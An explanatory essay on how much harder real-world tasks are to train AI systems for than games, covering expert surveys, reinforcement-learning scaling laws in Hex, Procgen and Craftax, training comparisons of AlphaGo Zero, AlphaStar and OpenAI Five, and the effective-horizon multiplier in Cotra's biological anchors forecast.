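One thought experiment is meant to get around this problem. Suppose that every animal species suddenly had as many neurons as humans do, with no added weight or energy use, and its brain then evolved for a hundred million years while its body stayed the same. If most species would end up doing science, suitable environments are common. The researchers who make the argument doubt that many would, because most animals live alone, can't handle tools, or would gain little from language. Their guess is reasonable but can't be checked. The thought experiment also doesn't fully avoid the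 original problem, because other animals share much of their evolutionary history with humans.

Critics object that a shortage of environments has rarely held back AI research. Nobody failed to master Go for lack of a good simulator, and there have usually been plenty of unsolved games and datasets to work on. The defenders answer that this only shows researchers had enough tasks for the progress they were making, not that those tasks would lead to general intelligence. They argue that environments are a bottleneck if researchers still wouldn't know what to train systems on, even with algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times more compute.

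In 2020, the strongest evidence against the argument was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict text. It showed a wide range of abilities although nobody had designed an environment to teach them. Human writing already contains language, concepts and examples of reasoning, so an AI doesn't have to invent them as our ancestors did. Some people who had found the argument persuasive gave it less weight after GPT-3. Others thought that predicting text might be like chess, a task that a system can do very well without learning to reason. Still others thought that the text was good enough and the network design was at fault.

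Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-3. In April 2026 the best one on record was 80% reliable on software tasks that take a human expert an hour and a half, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. This weakens the case that suitable environments are extremely rare. It doesn't settle whether text alone is enough, because developers now also train these models with reinforcement learning on tasks they choose or build for the purpose.

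The argument implies that "the real world" is too vague a description of what a system trains on to define the difficulty ratio. Two companies could aim for the same general abilities, and one might need a thousand times less training because it picked better tasks.

### Asking researchers how hard the tasks are

A forecaster can also ask experts instead of relying on theory. In 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed 352 machine learning researchers. They asked about human-level AI and about when each of 32 specific tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The tasks in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) include several games, but also folding laundry as quickly and as well as a typical clothing-shop employee and writing simple programs in Python.

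In principle, the answers rank the tasks by difficulty, since a respondent should expect harder tasks to take longer. The answers about games can also be checked against what happened.

The clearest case is the task of beating professional game testers at all Atari games without any game-specific knowledge. The median response was a 10% chance that this would be feasible by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. In 2020, DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard set. Grace (2020) judged in *Atari early* that the task was probably feasible by then, about six years before the median response's 50% date.

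There are some reasons for caution. The human testers had practised each game for only about two hours, and their scores were well below the best that Grace found online. The standard set includes only 57 of the hundreds of Atari games, although researchers picked 50 of those 57 at random from a longer list. Only 39 people answered the Atari question, and about half of them saw each of two wordings.

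The StarCraft result was less clear. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server in 2019 but did not beat the very best, as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) notes. It did not fully meet the condition, but it came close enough to show that the task was not far off.

Angry Birds, by contrast, may have taken longer than expected. In this game the player uses a catapult to knock down towers of blocks, and the task was to play new levels better than the best humans. Researchers expected this to take about three years, compared with nine or ten for Atari. Yet *Forecasting AI Progress* still described it in 2022 as the goal of a regular AI competition, which suggests that nobody had clearly achieved it. This evidence is thin, because the description repeats the wording of the original question almost exactly. If the description is right, the experts had the two games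 in the wrong order. However, large laboratories gave far less attention to Angry Birds than to Atari, so its slow progress may be due more to a lack of effort than to difficulty.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated almost all of the 2016 questions with 2,778 researchers. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website or fine-tune a language model by 2028. These tasks are closer to real jobs than playing Atari games is, and people can also check the results.

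More recent surveys describe tasks by how long they take a person instead of naming particular ones. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with excellent prediction records), and 2037 among the public. Such answers are easier to compare than forecasts about unrelated games, but they can go out of date quickly. METR, which measures these task lengths, added a newer model to its results while the survey was still open.

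A difficulty ratio would be hard to extract from any of these surveys, because a date combines an expert's view of the task with their expectations about computing power, better algorithms and where researchers will put their effort. Two people could agree that a task needs a thousand times more training than Go and still give dates ten years apart. The dates also depend on the wording of the question. Researchers in the 2016 survey tended to give earlier dates when asked for the year in which a task would reach a given probability than when asked for the probability by a given year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the surveys' overall forecasts also require judgement calls about how to turn a few answers from each person into a full forecast and how to combine those forecasts.

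### Does difficulty belong to the task or the learner?

How hard a combination lock is to open depends on what the learner already knows. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan prove that, for any RL algorithm, there is some lock on which it must try about half of all possible sequences. Their result assumes that the algorithm has no information about the lock, whereas somebody who already knows the code will open it on the first attempt.

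The same is true of less extreme tasks. Researchers can replace the random play-outs in the definition of the effective horizon with play by a system that already has some skill, such as one trained on human games. The environment stays the same, but H can fall a lot, because a skilled player is much more likely than a random one to find the right follow-up to a good move. Laidlaw and his colleagues tested this in 82 environments and report that the new values of H accurately predicted how much PPO's training would change.

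Extra rewards along the way can also make a task easier to learn without changing its best strategy. The effective horizon predicted this effect less well. In 77 modified grid worlds, its predictions correlated with the actual change in training at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. A simpler measure, which ignores rewards beyond a certain number of steps, did better for DQN, at 0.70.

Difficulty depends on both the task and the learner, including what the learner already knows and what help it gets. Some limits come from the task alone. If a drug takes six months to work, no learner can observe its effect in a week. But a system that already understands the biology may need to observe far fewer patients than one that doesn't.

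AlphaGo Zero is an awkward unit of comparison because it started from random moves and had a perfect simulator. A forecaster who compares it with a system that also starts with no prior knowledge will get a very large ratio, perhaps an infinite one. If the second system has already been trained on most of what people have written, the ratio could be far smaller, even though the real world is no less complicated.

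## How training cost grows from one game to a harder one

To measure the difficulty ratio rather than guess it, forecasters can start with games. They can train the same kind of program on an easy game and a harder one, then calculate the ratio of the training each required. Ratios from enough games may show a trend that can be extended towards real-world work. Carey suggested something like this in 2018, and researchers have since trained hundreds of small programs whose results give some idea of how well it works.

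### Coefficients and exponents

A *scaling law* is a formula for how one quantity, such as the training a system needs, changes with another, such as the size of its network. Most scaling laws in AI research are power laws:

> training needed = a × (network size)^b

Here *a* is the *coefficient* and *b* is the *exponent*. Suppose a game has an exponent of 1, and two real tasks are harder than the game in different ways. One has a coefficient 100 times larger. The other has the game's coefficient but an exponent of 1.25. The table shows how many times more training each task needs than the game.

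| Network size | Task with the larger coefficient | Task with the larger exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 100 | 10 |
| 10^8 | 100 | 100 |
| 10^12 | 100 | 1,000 |

A single difficulty ratio works at every scale only if the two tasks have the same exponent. Otherwise, a ratio measured on small networks will be wrong for large ones, and the error will grow with network size.

### A larger board

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The rules are the same at any board size, so a researcher can make the game harder just by enlarging the board. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained about 200 models with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

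Jones measured strength in Elo, the chess rating system, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. Each tenfold increase in training compute added the same number of Elo points on every board, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes. But with each step in board size, such as from 6×6 to 7×7, a program needed 4 times as much compute to do any better than random play and 7 times as much to play perfectly. The compute needed for perfect play grew faster because a larger board leaves more to learn between random and perfect play.

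Each one-cell increase in board width multiplies the training compute for perfect play by about 7. Going from 3×3 to 9×9 takes six steps, so perfect play takes about 118,000 times as much training compute on the larger board. A full-size Go board is 19×19, and the ten further steps multiply compute by 7^10, or about 280 million. If perfect play on the 9×9 board takes 10^17 FLOP, the most that Jones allowed for a run at that board size, 19×19 Hex would take 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 180 times OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero.

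This number is unreliable because it extends a trend by ten steps when the data cover only six, and a small error in the multiplier compounds at every step. A different fit to the same experiments implies a multiplier of about 9.6 instead of 7, which turns 280 million into 6.8 billion. The answer also depends on the skill required. For a program that only has to beat random play, the multiplier is 4 and the total is about a million. These figures are also for Hex on a 19×19 board, which is a different game from Go.

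Jones also warns that such smooth results may be unique to Hex, but Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, also found power laws when they trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law* (2025), a survey, reports that playing strength in these games grows as compute to the power of about 0.55, so an agent should win about 78% of its games against one with a tenth of its compute. But the power laws don't hold in checkers or in Oware, a West African board game, where larger networks sometimes play worse.

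Hex results from smaller boards can give a decent estimate of the compute needed to train on a 10×10 board, without any training on that board. The method is less useful for the real world, because extending it would require knowing how many steps away the real world is, and nobody has an equivalent of board size for a task such as running a hospital.

### Using compute as the score

Board games make skill easy to measure, because two programs can play each other. Many tasks only have a score, which may not rise evenly with skill. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooting game, the player gets one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for reaching the end of the level. Getting to 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but a player who can do that doesn't have to improve much to reach 15 or 20.

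Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by replacing an agent's score with its *intrinsic performance*, the least compute needed to train a network of any size, within the same family of networks, to reach that score. If averaging 15 points takes at least 10^15 FLOP, then every agent that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 10^15 FLOP, however much compute its own training used.

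With this measure, they found that the same formula fitted all their environments, once they left out the start of training:

> I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (E_c / E)^α_E

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of adjustable settings in the network, and E is the number of interactions with the environment. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. One term shrinks as the network grows and the other shrinks as it gets more experience, so a network needs both size and experience to perform well.

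Training compute is roughly proportional to N × E, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger network and more experience. The formula implies that the best network size grows as a power of the budget, with an exponent of 1/(1 + α_N/α_E). If this exponent is 0.5, a network ten times larger should get ten times as much experience, and if the exponent is higher, the network should get less than ten times as much.

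Hilton and his colleagues measured this exponent in three settings: the Procgen games StarPilot, CoinRun and FruitBot, each in an easy and a hard mode; a one-against-one version of the battle game Dota 2; and a toy task in which the agent names handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. The table also shows what each exponent implies for the amount of training experience, and includes a 2022 measurement for language models for comparison.

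| Setting | Exponent for network size | Extra experience for a network ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen games | 0.40 to 0.65 | 32 to 3.5 times |
| Language models | about 0.50 | 10 times |
| Digit task | 0.66 to 0.80 | 3.3 to 1.8 times |
| Dota 2, one against one | about 0.76 | 2.1 times |

These differences have enormous effects over a long extrapolation. For a network 100 million times larger, an exponent of 0.40 implies a trillion times more experience, while 0.80 implies only 100 times more. But the exponents may not really differ. An earlier measurement for language models, with a method closer to the one used here, gave 0.73 instead of 0.50. Hilton and his colleagues say that careful enough measurement might give about 0.5 everywhere, but they consider their own results inconclusive.

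They are more confident that the coefficients differ. Dota 2 and the easiest version of the digit task have very similar exponents, yet a network of the same size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 to make the best use of compute. This is close to a difficulty ratio measured in experience, but it compares how long each network should train before a larger one would use compute better, not how long each takes to reach equal skill. Equal skill would be hard to define across a battle game and a digit-reading task anyway.

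Hard and easy modes of the same Procgen game had fairly similar exponents. The researchers suspect that people call a game easy when a near-perfect score takes little training, even if the last few points take a lot more. CoinRun, where the agent either gets the coin or doesn't, gives some idea of how much more. Their fit implies that cutting the ratio of failures to successes tenfold takes about 320 times as much compute in easy mode and 120 times as much in hard mode. A difficulty ratio for a system that works most of the time could therefore be a hundred times too small for one that has to be reliable.

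Intrinsic performance is of limited use for forecasting because it translates a score into compute only if somebody has already trained an agent to reach that score. To estimate the compute needed to reach a level that no system has reached, a forecaster has to use a measure of skill in the formula that itself changes smoothly, such as a rating from matches.

### A longer horizon on the digit task

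One reason coefficients can differ is that some tasks make it harder to tell which actions earned a reward. Hilton and his colleagues tested this on the digit task because they could change the delay without changing anything else.

At each step the agent sees a random digit, names it, and immediately gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The answer does not affect which digit comes next. The researchers made the learning algorithm also credit earlier answers for each reward, to an extent set by h, which they call the *horizon length*. When h is 1, a reward counts only towards the answer that earned it, but when h is 256, the longest setting, it also counts towards hundreds of earlier answers that did not affect it.

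The task is the same at every horizon, but the feedback gets noisier. A learner can cancel this noise by averaging over more samples, and twice as much noise variance takes twice as many samples. The theory predicts that the variance has a fixed part, which comes from the task, and a part that grows in proportion to h. The number of samples needed for a given level of skill should then be:

> samples = A + B × h

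The researchers counted how many samples each network needed to name 99% of the digits correctly, and the results followed this formula closely. The fit was worse for large networks and short horizons. At the shortest horizons, lengthening h reduced the number of samples needed, which the researchers attributed to poorly chosen training settings.

The fixed part can matter a lot. Suppose A is a million samples and B is 10,000. Lengthening the horizon from 1 to 100 roughly doubles the number of samples needed, but lengthening it from 10,000 to a million multiplies that number by about 99. Cotra's 2020 forecast assumes that the training required grows in proportion to a broader kind of horizon, so a large fixed part would lower its estimates.

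Once the horizon is long enough, doubling it roughly doubles the compute needed at every network size. A longer horizon therefore mostly changes the coefficient and has little effect on the exponent. The exponent seemed to fall somewhat at longer horizons, but the researchers attribute this to not training the large networks long enough to measure it properly.

If the result holds more generally, it makes a difficulty ratio easier to justify, because delayed feedback would multiply the training needed by about the same factor at every scale. But the digit task leaves out much of what makes delayed feedback hard to learn from. The agent gets a reward whenever it names a digit correctly, so it never has to discover a long sequence of actions before seeing any reward, as it would with a combination lock. Real tasks with distant rewards often involve that kind of search, which could change the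 exponent as well as the multiplier.

### A forecast for two games, tested

A group at Google DeepMind said that none of these studies had properly tested whether their laws could predict larger runs. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues fitted laws to small runs and compared the predictions with runs that used up to 100 times as much compute.

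They used Starpilot again, along with Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources, fights and descends through a series of floors. To get a smooth measure of skill, they created matches for these single-player games. Two agents play the same fixed set of levels, and the one with the higher score on each level wins it. They then calculated each agent's Elo rating from the win rates.

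The researchers fitted the laws on runs between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP. They predicted the best network size and the rating at 10^18 FLOP, then trained agents of the predicted size with 10^19 FLOP.

| | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Best network size at 10^18 FLOP | 31% too high | 3% too high |
| Elo at 10^18 FLOP, predicted and actual | 1,152 and 1,111 | 2,043 and 2,088 |
| Elo at 10^19 FLOP, predicted and actual | 1,393 and 1,312 | 2,267 and 2,186 |

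At 10^19 FLOP, both agents were rated about 80 points below the prediction, so an agent with the predicted rating would beat the real one about 61% of the time. According to the fitted laws, tenfold more compute adds 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, so the laws underestimated the compute needed to reach the actual ratings by a little more than a factor of two. An error of that size would be tiny in a forecast of AGI. Some of the shortfall may be bad luck in the choice of network, because the researchers trained only one size for each game at this scale.

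Ordinary game scores extrapolated much worse. In Craftax, a law of the same form didn't even fit the scores from the small runs.

The best network size grew with compute at almost the same rate in both games, with exponents of 0.44 and 0.43, but the coefficients were again far apart. By these laws, the network size that is best for Craftax at 10^18 FLOP would be best for Starpilot at roughly 1/600 of that compute. This calculation is rough, and the two games used different network designs.

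Craftax also produced an irregularity. Zheng and her colleagues compared two networks, and the larger did better at 10^14 FLOP, the smaller at 3 × 10^14, and the larger again at 10^15.

The researchers think this happened because the agent replaced one skill with another. It first learned to fight enemies, which is fairly easy and earns rewards. With more training, it learned to enter the dungeon on the second level, which is harder to find but more rewarding. The door to that level is always open, so the agent didn't need to fight on the way and stopped fighting. An agent that swaps one skill for another doesn't need a larger network, and a smaller network can play more of the game for the same compute. Success rates for the two skills fit this explanation, but the researchers call it a conjecture. They connect it to *ray interference*, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses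 learning from another.

Someone who studied only the runs from 10^14 to 3 × 10^14 FLOP would have concluded that more compute calls for a smaller network. The overall trend returned within roughly another threefold increase in compute, but the game involved a few competing skills, and most jobs involve many more. Zheng and her colleagues doubt that one scaling law applies to every environment and note that another learning algorithm might not show the same irregularity.

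Their ratings also have no meaning outside each game. The Craftax agent's rating of 2,186 doesn't make it better than the Starpilot agent, which is rated 1,312. Ratings can predict how often next year's agent will beat this year's, but not when an agent will be good enough for a particular job.

### Comparing whole projects by years of play

Small experiments let researchers keep most things the same. A cruder approach is to compare how long the famous game-playing systems were trained, and by this measure StarCraft II was easier than Go.

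Carey's figure of 285 years of play for AlphaGo Zero assumes an hour per game and covers only the first half of the shorter of its two training runs. At the same rate, the whole shorter run comes to about 560 years and the longer one to about 3,300.

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) says that each agent in its January 2019 system experienced up to 200 years of play during 14 days of training. That figure is per agent, and the system trained a league of agents that played against each other. The version that beat professionals 5–0 played only one of the three races, on one map.

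*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the later version of AlphaStar, which played all three races. Its twelve agents trained for 44 days, each on twice as many chips as an agent in the earlier version. Each agent therefore used about six times as much chip time. If practice grew in proportion, each had up to about 1,250 years of it, and the twelve together had up to about 15,000. The 200-year figure is for the earlier version, which was much weaker than the system people usually mean by AlphaStar.

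OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI (2019) reports that the version that beat the world champions had 45,000 years of self-play over ten months, up from about 10,000 when an earlier version lost at a 2018 tournament. The same announcement gives an average of 250 years a day, which over ten months would be about 76,000 years, so at least one of these figures is inexact. The total also depends on whether each of a team's five bots is counted separately. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reports 180 years of games a day, or 900 if they are, which would turn 45,000 years into 225,000.

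On the usual figures, Dota 2 took about 160 times as much practice as Go, and StarCraft II took less than Go. Yet DeepMind lists several ways StarCraft II is harder than Go: players can't see everything, play is in real time, the benefits of early choices may appear only much later, and there are about 10^26 possible actions at each step. Dota 2 has most of the same difficulties, so one would expect the two video games to need similar amounts of practice, and both to need much more than Go.

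This is largely because AlphaStar began by imitating people, whereas AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five learned without human games. Imitation alone put the later version of AlphaStar above 84% of human players. Human games also guided its later reinforcement learning, because an agent that can fight on the ground will usually do worse when it first tries building aircraft, and may never learn that they are useful. In a simplified test, the full method reached an Elo of 1,540. Without human data it reached 149, compared with 418 for the game's "very easy" built-in opponent.

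Measuring training in years is also misleading, because a year of StarCraft II contains far more decisions than a year of Go. At an hour per game, a year of Go contains fewer than two million moves. AlphaStar made about 280 actions a minute in its professional matches, or 147 million a year. At that rate, its 200 years of training would contain about 29 billion actions, over fifty times the number of moves in AlphaGo Zero's 285 years, so StarCraft II again ranks above Go when training is measured in decisions.

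The choice of measure makes even more difference for OpenAI Five. *Dota 2 with large scale deep reinforcement learning* (Berner et al.) reports that OpenAI Five learned from about two million frames every two seconds, which comes to roughly 26 trillion over ten months. The table compares it with AlphaGo Zero on several measures.

| Measure | AlphaGo Zero | OpenAI Five | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves or frames, to halfway through the shorter Go run | 0.5 billion | 26 trillion | about 50,000 |
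| Years of play, to the same point | 285 | 45,000 | 158 |
| Years of play, longer Go run | 3,300 | 45,000 | 14 |
| Petaflop/s-days, to halfway through the shorter Go run | about 80 | 800 | 10 |
| Petaflop/s-days, longer Go run | probably 1,860 | 800 | 0.4 |

Depending on the row, Dota 2 was either 50,000 times harder than Go or less than half as hard. The compute ratios are low because OpenAI Five, unlike AlphaGo Zero, chose its actions without searching ahead. None of the rows is wrong, but a forecast that mixes them could be off by several orders of magnitude.

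The comparison is also uneven because AlphaGo Zero learned the whole of Go, whereas OpenAI Five used only 17 heroes. Training slowed very little when OpenAI went from 5 heroes to 18, and the company expected the same with more. It then trained with up to 25. With those heroes, the system reached about the level of the top 5% of players but wasn't improving fast enough to reach professional level in time. So even within one game, the small slowdown up to 18 heroes was a poor guide to training with more. OpenAI didn't know whether the network was too small, the matches were badly chosen or the new heroes needed longer.

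### Beyond the simulator

OpenAI had expected Dota 2 to need new algorithms but found that it mainly needed more training. This gives some support to extending the same trend to the real world. But 45,000 years of practice is possible only because a computer can run many games at once, and OpenAI noted that this much experience can be impractical to get outside a game or simulation.

How much this matters depends on the job. A company could give 45,000 copies of an agent a computer desktop each and collect 45,000 years of practice in a year, but it couldn't do the same with 45,000 power stations. Some physical skills fall in between because they can be practiced in simulation. OpenAI trained a robotic hand entirely in simulation to turn a block, and the hand then worked in reality. A simulator may only have to be good enough for the skill in question, and building one for a hand and a block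 is far easier than for a company full of people.

Hilton and his colleagues extended their formula to include the cost of running the environment, and found that it is usually wasteful to use a network much cheaper to run than the environment it learns from. When each trial is expensive, a developer should therefore use a larger network and fewer trials. Trends from games, where trials cost almost nothing, will tend to overstate how much experience a developer should use on an expensive real task. Even an infinitely large network still needs some experience, which limits how far trials can be reduced. The experiments all started from untrained networks, but researchers now fit similar laws to reinforcement learning on language models, which start with a great deal of knowledge.

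A careful forecast over two orders of magnitude seems believable within one simulated environment. Across environments, the evidence shows little more than that the coefficient can differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands. It doesn't show how fast difficulty rises from these tasks to real work, because Hex boards, handwritten digits and Dota 2 heroes share no common scale with real jobs.

The comparison also has a selection problem. It includes Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 because AI systems beat top players at them with budgets that laboratories were willing to spend. A game that would have needed a thousand times more training is missing because nobody finished the training. A trend fitted to the successes will therefore probably underestimate how much training the next task needs.

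## Delayed feedback as the multiplier in the biological anchors forecast

A Go program learns who won as soon as the game ends, but someone who starts a company may wait years to find out whether the plan was good. Ajeya Cotra (2020) built the forecast in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* around that difference. She multiplies the training a system needs by its *effective horizon length*, which serves much the same purpose as a difficulty ratio.

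Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defines transformative AI (TAI) as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. The biological anchors are quantities, such as the computation a brain performs or the information in a genome, that she uses as starting points for estimating training compute.

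### One word and one project

Training improves a model through many small changes. The effective horizon length is the average amount of experience the model has to process before anyone can tell, at a chosen level of confidence, whether such a change helped or hurt. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes this definition and Cotra's list of things that lengthen the horizon: rare or inaccurate scores, consequences that take a long time to play out, results affected by luck, and situations that matter a lot but seldom come up.

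The unit is the *subjective second*, roughly the amount of experience a person takes in during one second. People read three or four words a second, so CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, counts three or four words processed by a language model as one subjective second, however long the computer takes.

Predicting the next word has one of the shortest horizons. The text contains the right answer, so the model gets several scores per subjective second. By contrast, a model that runs a project for 1,000 hours over six months gets only one score, at the end, when the sales figures show whether the product succeeded. The word predictor would have received more than ten million scores in 1,000 hours of experience.

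If only the final result counts, the project's effective horizon is at least 3.6 million subjective seconds, compared with about one second for predicting the next word. It could be longer, because a well-run project can fail through bad luck, so one result may not be enough to judge a change.

The definition confused some early readers, who pointed out that it describes an amount of data but its unit is a length of time. Converting data into time requires estimating how long a person would take to process it, which is easy for text but much harder for data such as spreadsheets or a robot's sensor readings.

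Taken literally, the definition would also give even next-word prediction a horizon far longer than a second, because a small improvement only shows up over many words. The numbers make more sense if the horizon is the length of one useful piece of feedback and the many repetitions are counted separately, as they are in the training formula.

### The training formula

Cotra estimates training compute as:

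> training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

| Symbol | Meaning | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| F | FLOP the model performs per subjective second | 10^16 |
| H | Effective horizon length, in subjective seconds | 1 to 10^9 |
| P | Parameters, the adjustable settings in the network | 3 × 10^14 |
| α | How fast the need for data grows with network size | about 0.8 |
| K | A constant that sets the overall amount of data | about 1,700 |

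The last part, K × P^α, is the number of effective horizons the model has to go through, which is roughly the number of pieces of feedback it needs. With these values it is about 6.5 × 10^14, or two per parameter. Multiplying by H gives the seconds of experience, and multiplying that by F gives the compute. With α at 0.8, a network ten times larger needs about six times as much feedback.

Cotra bases F on an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. She multiplies this by ten because she expects the network designs of 2020 to be less efficient than evolution's. She then gets P by assuming that a network performs about 30 operations per parameter per subjective second, in line with existing designs.

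The formula gives 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP for a task as short as next-word prediction and 2.3 × 10^37 FLOP for the 1,000-hour project. The network is the same in both cases, so the 3.6-million-fold difference comes entirely from H. In this formula, every second of experience takes the same amount of compute, so the difficulty ratio is the same whether it is measured in experience or in compute.

The formula has the same structure as the one based on Carey's milestones, except that the amount of experience required depends on the size of the network. Even with a horizon of one second, Cotra's model needs about 20 million years of experience, 72,000 times the 285 years that Carey's assumptions give for AlphaGo Zero. Much of the apparent real-world difficulty in her totals is therefore the experience needed to train a very large network on any task.

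### From 10^31 to 10^38

Cotra calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She considers anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and divides the possibilities into three ranges, each covering three orders of magnitude. Within each range, she treats every order of magnitude as equally likely.

| Range | Horizon | Median horizon | Median training compute | Weight |
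|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |

The report gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long range, but this must be an error, since a range that started there would be wider than the other two and have a median well below a year. The compute medians are also only approximate. Only the horizon changes from row to row, so each median should be 1,000 times the one above, but the printed figures rise by a factor of about 3,000.

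The other 35% goes to possibilities outside these ranges. Cotra gives 5% to the human-lifetime anchor, 10% to an anchor based on the genome and 10% to one based on the computation in all of animal evolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the remaining 10% allows for every anchor being far too low.

The genome anchor combines a long horizon with moderate compute. It assumes that a model needs one to 32 years of experience per piece of feedback, but only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome. Its median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, below that of the medium range. A long horizon therefore requires extreme amounts of compute only if the network also has an enormous number of parameters. Cotra doubts that researchers could soon design a network that compact, though she thinks the genome may be a clue to how little a model has to learn over long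 horizons.

Most of the weights are personal judgements, but one adjustment rests on evidence. Cotra reduced the probability of totals below 10^27 FLOP because nobody had yet trained a transformative model. This removed about a tenth of the short range's probability and barely affected the other ranges.

### The case for a long horizon

The argument that would put transformative AI near the top of the table has three premises:

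1. Long tasks give rare feedback.
2. A model that gets rare feedback needs proportionally more experience.
3. Transformative tasks are long.

If all three premises hold, training a transformative model takes thousands or millions of times more experience than training a network of the same size to predict text. Each premise is at least partly right but has exceptions, and a large enough exception to any one reduces the required experience by orders of magnitude.

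### Do long tasks give rare feedback?

The final result of a long task comes rarely, but a model doesn't have to learn from that alone. Cotra compares this to bringing up children. A small child brushes its teeth to please its parents, not to avoid fillings ten years later, and their approval gives it daily feedback on a long-term goal. Human reviewers can give a model similar interim feedback, or the model can imitate experts who have already learned what works.

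Developers may be able to limit the cost of human feedback by training a second, smaller model to predict what reviewers would approve of, then using it to score the main model as often as they like. This works best if recognising good work is much easier than producing it.

Another method is to break a long decision into many short reasoning steps, run them, and train the model to reach the same conclusion directly. AlphaGo Zero did something similar. Its search gave the network a better choice to copy at every move, as well as the result at the end of the game.

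The delay can also add little compute if the model isn't running while it waits. Suppose a model spends an hour choosing an investment and the result arrives five years later. Training needs compute for the hour of thinking and perhaps for a simulation of the five years, which Cotra expects to need much less compute than the model. The effective horizon for compute is closer to an hour than to five years. Without a simulation, the result still takes five years to arrive.

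All these methods require someone or something to tell good work from bad before the final result is known. This is realistic for tidy code or a polite reply to a customer, but much less so for a new research programme or a business strategy, where experienced people often disagree and are often wrong. If an early score misjudges the work, the long horizon remains, because only the final result reveals the mistake.

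### Does rare feedback need proportionally more experience?

Cotra's formula assumes that doubling the horizon doubles the experience needed. One reader of the draft asked where this assumption came from and suggested the relationship might be logarithmic, exponential or something else. Cotra agreed that the uncertainty was important and said it made her give more weight both to the short range and to the possibility that all her estimates were too low.

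She still expected proportional growth in clean, artificial cases. For example, she predicted that inserting a blank frame after every normal frame of an Atari game would double the compute needed for training. She is probably right about that case, but blank frames only make each piece of experience longer, without making it harder to work out which action led to the reward.

Hilton and his colleagues later found roughly proportional growth on their digit-naming task once the horizon was long enough, and the same need to average out noise should arise in other tasks.

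A theoretical result seems at first to contradict the premise. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) studied tabular reinforcement learning, in which the learner treats every situation as a separate entry in a finite table. Other researchers had conjectured in 2018 that longer episodes must require many more episodes of practice, perhaps in proportion to their length. Wang and colleagues disproved this by showing that the number of episodes only has to grow with a power of the logarithm of episode length.

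The proof starts with a list of strategies long enough to include a nearly optimal one for any environment of the given size. The list is enormous, but the number of episodes needed to test it depends only on the logarithm of its length. The algorithm then tests many strategies on the same experience. When a strategy takes an action that has already been tried in the same situation, the algorithm can reuse a recorded result instead of going back to the environment. It collects new episodes only when its records run out too often.

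The theorem has several conditions:

- The numbers of situations and actions are finite and stay fixed as episodes get longer.
- Rewards are never negative, and the total for an episode is at most 1, whatever its length.
- The learner only has to come close to the best strategy, and may fail with some small probability.

The result matters less for Cotra's forecast than the title suggests, because Wang and colleagues count episodes and she counts seconds. If episodes become 1,000 times longer and the learner needs about as many of them, it still needs about 1,000 times more experience, which is her proportional rule. If its conditions hold, the theorem rules out a further penalty in which long tasks also need vastly more attempts.

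Its conditions also differ greatly from those of real work. A longer project usually brings more kinds of situation rather than more time in the same ones, and the bound grows as the fifth power of the number of situations. With just 1,000 situations and ten actions, the bound exceeds 10^19 episodes. This is an upper limit and a poor guide to what a good algorithm would need. The method also has to evaluate a huge list of strategies, so it may not save compute even though it saves experience.

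Under different assumptions, the number of samples needed can grow much faster than the length of the task. If each step between an action and its outcome makes the signal slightly less clear, the number of samples needed to credit the early action grows exponentially with the number of steps. Checking the work at intervals prevents this, so the argument again depends on whether anyone can judge unfinished work.

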